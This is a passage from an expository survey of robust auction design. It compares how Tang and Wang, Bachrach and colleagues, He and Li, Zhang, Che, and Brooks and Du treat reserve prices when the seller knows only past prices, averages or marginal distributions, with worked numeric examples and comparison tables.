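In a variant of the example, Tang and Wang spread the low values out between 1 and 2 in a way that makes F regular while leaving optimal revenue at 1.51. The ordinary second-price auction then earns 1.51 from every group of independent bidders that fits the prices. A version of Myerson's auction that treats all bids between 1 and 2 as tied also earns 1.51 from identical bidders, but at most 1.465 from the group with one absent member. Both auctions are optimal if the bidders are identical, so a seller who looked only at that case would have no reason to prefer either.

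For price records of any shape, Tang and Wang prove that the best reserve in a second-price auction guarantees at least 2 − √2, or 58.6%, of the highest guarantee that any auction could offer. Let A be the most that a single posted price could earn from identical bidders. A second-price auction with that price as its reserve earns at least A from every group of bidders consistent with the records. Against a group with only two active bidders, like the one above, no auction earns more than (1 + 1/√2)·A. The ratio of A to (1 + 1/√2)·A is 2 − √2. In the example, the second-price auction guarantees at least 1.314/1.465, or 90%, of the highest possible guarantee. Whether the 58.6% bound can be improved in general is an open question.

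### When the seller knows only an average

Bachrach and colleagues assume the seller has less information. She knows that bidders' values are i.i.d. and lie between 0 and 1, but beyond that she knows only an average.

Suppose the seller knows the average price. A second-price auction without a reserve guarantees her that average, because it earns that amount whatever F is. To show that no auction can guarantee more, Bachrach and colleagues use an equal-revenue distribution, under which the virtual value is zero everywhere except at the top. If there are two bidders and the average price is 0.5, the distribution that fits runs from 0.293 to 1. The optimal auction for it earns 1 − (1 − 0.293)² = 0.5 by the earlier formula, so reserves, lotteries and fees cannot raise revenue.

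Bachrach and colleagues prove that every positive reserve, fixed or random, lowers the guarantee. Suppose the average past price is 0.5. If the reserve is above 0.5, all bidders might have a value of exactly 0.5, and nothing would sell. If the reserve is 0.4 and there are two bidders, each might have a value of 0.39 with probability 0.575 and 1 otherwise, which also gives an average price of 0.5. Both bidders are then below the reserve 33% of the time, and each lost sale costs the seller 0.39. Exactly one is above it 49% of the time, and the reserve then raises the price by only 0.01. Average revenue falls from 0.5 to 0.376.

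The answer changes if the seller knows the average *highest* value, which she could learn from the winning bids in sealed second-price auctions. With two bidders and an average of 0.5, an auction without a reserve guarantees only the 0.086 found earlier. The best auction guarantees 0.2095, more than twice as much. It draws its reserve at random because values could fall just below any fixed reserve. The reserve is never below 0.111 and is below about 0.38 half the time. The worst case is an equal-revenue distribution from 0.111 to 1, under which any reserve in that range earns the seller 0.2095.

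If bidders need not be identical or independent, the guarantee from the same average falls to 0.187. The worst case is then a single active bidder. The auction that achieves this guarantee draws the reserve at random between a = 0.187 and 1, with density 1/(x·ln(1/a)). The seller gets at least the reserve whenever the item sells, so her revenue is at least the integral from a to 1 of x·(1 − G1(x)) times this density. The x cancels, leaving the integral of 1 − G1 from a to 1, divided by ln(1/a). The integral of 1 − G1 from 0 to 1 is the average highest value, 0.5, and the part below a is at most a. Revenue is therefore at least (0.5 − 0.187)/1.678 = 0.187.

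A seller may know both averages. With two bidders and an average highest value of 0.5, these are the guarantees for different average prices:

| Average price | Best auction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Random reserve | 0.276 |
| 0.15 | Random reserve | 0.218 |
| 0.2095 | No reserve or a random one | 0.2095 |
| 0.30 | No reserve | 0.300 |

Above the threshold of 0.2095, also knowing the average highest value doesn't help. Below it, a lower average price raises the guarantee. When the average highest value is 0.5 and the average price is 0.10, bidders can't always be competing with each other, so lone bidders must be common. In the worst case for that row, each bidder has value 0 about 59% of the time. A reserve price then lets the seller collect from lone bidders who would otherwise pay nothing.

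### Why the two papers disagree about reserves

Tang and Wang recommend a reserve, while Bachrach and colleagues prove that any reserve lowers the guarantee. Both start from past prices, but they differ in how much of the record the seller uses. Whether the extra detail helps depends on independence. Bachrach and colleagues describe their averages as benchmarks and don't suggest that a real seller would know only these.

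The table gives the best guarantee under each combination of assumptions for an example with two bidders, where past prices are uniform between 0 and 1 and so average 0.5.

| What the seller relies on | Values independent | Values related in any way |
|---|---|---|
| The average price | 0.500, no reserve | 0.500, no reserve |
| The whole distribution of prices | 0.603, reserve of 2/3 | 0.500, no reserve |

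An average price of 0.5 is consistent with values that are always 0.5 and with the equal-revenue distribution from 0.293 to 1. If bidders are independent, the full record of prices rules out both, because neither would produce uniformly distributed prices. A reserve of 2/3 is safe for all the remaining possibilities.

If bidders' values may be related, the full record of past prices no longer helps the seller raise her guarantee. Any distribution of past prices could come from bidders who always share a single value, equal to the price. The whole gain from the sale is then the price, and no auction that bidders join willingly can earn more than that on average. The second-price auction without a reserve always earns the average price, so its guarantee is the highest possible. To raise her guarantee with a reserve, the seller needs other evidence, of the kinds described in the previous section,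 that lone high bidders exist.

### When the seller knows F but not how values are related

Other economists have studied a seller who knows F but not how the bidders' values are related. She cannot learn F from past prices alone without assuming that the values are independent. He and Li (2020), in *Correlation-Robust Auction Design*, suggest that she might instead estimate F by studying a small random sample of buyers.

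He and Li find the relation between bidders' values that gives the seller the lowest expected revenue in a second-price auction without a reserve. With n bidders, one chosen at random has a value from the top 1/n of the distribution, and the others all have the same value, drawn from the rest. The price is that shared value, so the seller gains nothing from the strong bidder's higher one. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price is uniform between 0 and 1 − 1/n and averages (1 − 1/n)/2.

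If each bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, a second-price auction without a reserve guarantees the seller an average of 0.375 with four bidders and 0.45 with ten. No auction can guarantee more than 0.5, the average value of one bidder, because all the bidders might share the same value. The second-price auction therefore guarantees at least 75% of the maximum with four bidders and 90% with ten. For any distribution of values between 0 and 1, its guarantee falls short of the maximum by at most 1/n, where n is the number of bidders. A reserve of 1/2, which is best for independent bidders, earns only 0.375 if everyone shares one value, however many bidders there are. He and Li see this as one explanation for the low reserves that real sellers use.

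With few bidders the seller can do better by drawing the reserve at random. The journal version, *Correlation-robust auction design* (He and Li, 2022), shows that a random reserve gives the highest guarantee among auctions in which bidders have a dominant strategy and only the highest bidder can win. For two bidders, Zhang (2021), in *Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions*, found a particularly simple case. Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1 and the reserve is uniform over the same range. If the two values are v(1) and v(2), the reserve is below v(2) with probability v(2), and the winner then pays v(2). If the reserve falls between the two values, the winner pays the reserve. Average revenue is

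v(2)² + (v(1)² − v(2)²)/2 = (v(1)² + v(2)²)/2

This is a sum of one term for each bidder, so its average depends only on F and not on how the two values are related. For uniform values the average is always 1/3, whereas the ordinary second-price auction earned between 1/4 and 1/2 in the earlier examples.

Zhang proves that this uniform reserve has the highest guarantee of any auction with dominant strategies if enough bidders have the highest possible value and the density below that value meets a further condition. Uniform values don't meet the first condition, and the seller does better by drawing the reserve from a shorter range. The table compares four choices for two bidders with uniform values.

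| Reserve | Independent values | One shared value | Worst relation between values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Fixed at 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Random, 0 to 0.75 | 0.380 | 0.406 | 0.375 |

Zhang shows that for any F, some random reserve from this family has a higher guarantee than every fixed reserve and every posted price. With more bidders, the random reserves shift sharply towards zero. With ten bidders and a range of 0 to 1, half of them are below 0.002.

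*Distributionally Robust Optimal Auction Design under Mean Constraints* (Che, 2019) assumes the seller knows even less, only each bidder's average value and the range of possible values. With two bidders who each average 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1, an auction without a reserve guarantees no revenue, because one bidder might always have value 1 and the other 0, with each equally likely to be the high one. The best random reserve guarantees an average revenue of about 0.317. In the worst case, one bidder has value 0.317 in every auction, though either bidder may be the one, and the other's value varies between 0.317 and 1 so that every reserve in that range earns the same on average.

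Che proves that this auction has the highest guarantee in a broad class of auctions that includes all the standard formats, and that the reserve becomes negligible as bidders are added. In this example, the guarantee rises from 0.317 to at least 0.375 if the seller knows that the values are uniform, not just that they average 0.5.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Benjamin Brooks and Songzi Du, who have developed much of the theory of worst-case design, also explain an objection to it. In an example from *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2025), one mechanism earns 1 in every possible situation, and another earns 2 in all but one, where it earns 0. The first has the higher guarantee, but a seller would sensibly choose the second if the bad situation were far-fetched. Brooks and Du suggest checking whether the worst case is plausible, and narrowing the set of possibilities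 if it isn't.

Tang and Wang's result passes this test easily, because its worst case is a group of identical, independent bidders, the standard model that the seller would probably have used anyway. She loses nothing by planning for it compared with ordinary practice, and she earns more if the bidders differ. The result's weak point is that it assumes independence, which limits what the worst case can be. Brooks and Du think it would be an extraordinary coincidence if real values were exactly independent. In the earlier example with two bidders, the reserve of 2/3 earns more than no reserve only if the bidders share one value in less than 32% of auctions.

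The advice to set no reserve is more cautious, and how much revenue it gives up depends on the bidders. With two bidders whose values are uniform, the average price is 1/3 and the best reserve would earn 5/12, so setting no reserve gives up a fifth of the possible revenue. If each bidder instead has value 1 with probability 0.707 and 0 otherwise, the average price is 0.5 and a reserve of 1 would earn 0.914. But this seller can see that all her past prices are 0 or 1. If she used only the average, she would ignore this, and the pessimism would come more from that choice than from the worst-case method.

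In the table for two uniform bidders, drawing the reserve at random between 0 and 0.75 earns 0.380 if values are independent, 9% less than the best fixed reserve, but it raises the lowest possible revenue from 0.313 to 0.375. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the seller thinks it is that values are related, and in which direction. When similar lots attract similar bids, as in timber auctions, a shared value is a more realistic risk than values that always add up to 1.

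Another way to avoid undue pessimism is to judge an auction by its revenue as a share of what the seller could have earned if she had known the distribution. Tang and Wang point out that this criterion works poorly when the seller knows only past prices. If one bidder would pay a million and the other's value is uniform between 0 and 1, past prices are uniform between 0 and 1, as they could be with two ordinary bidders. With the million-value bidder, a reserve of 2/3 earns 0.722 on average, while a seller who knew the distribution could have earned almost a million.
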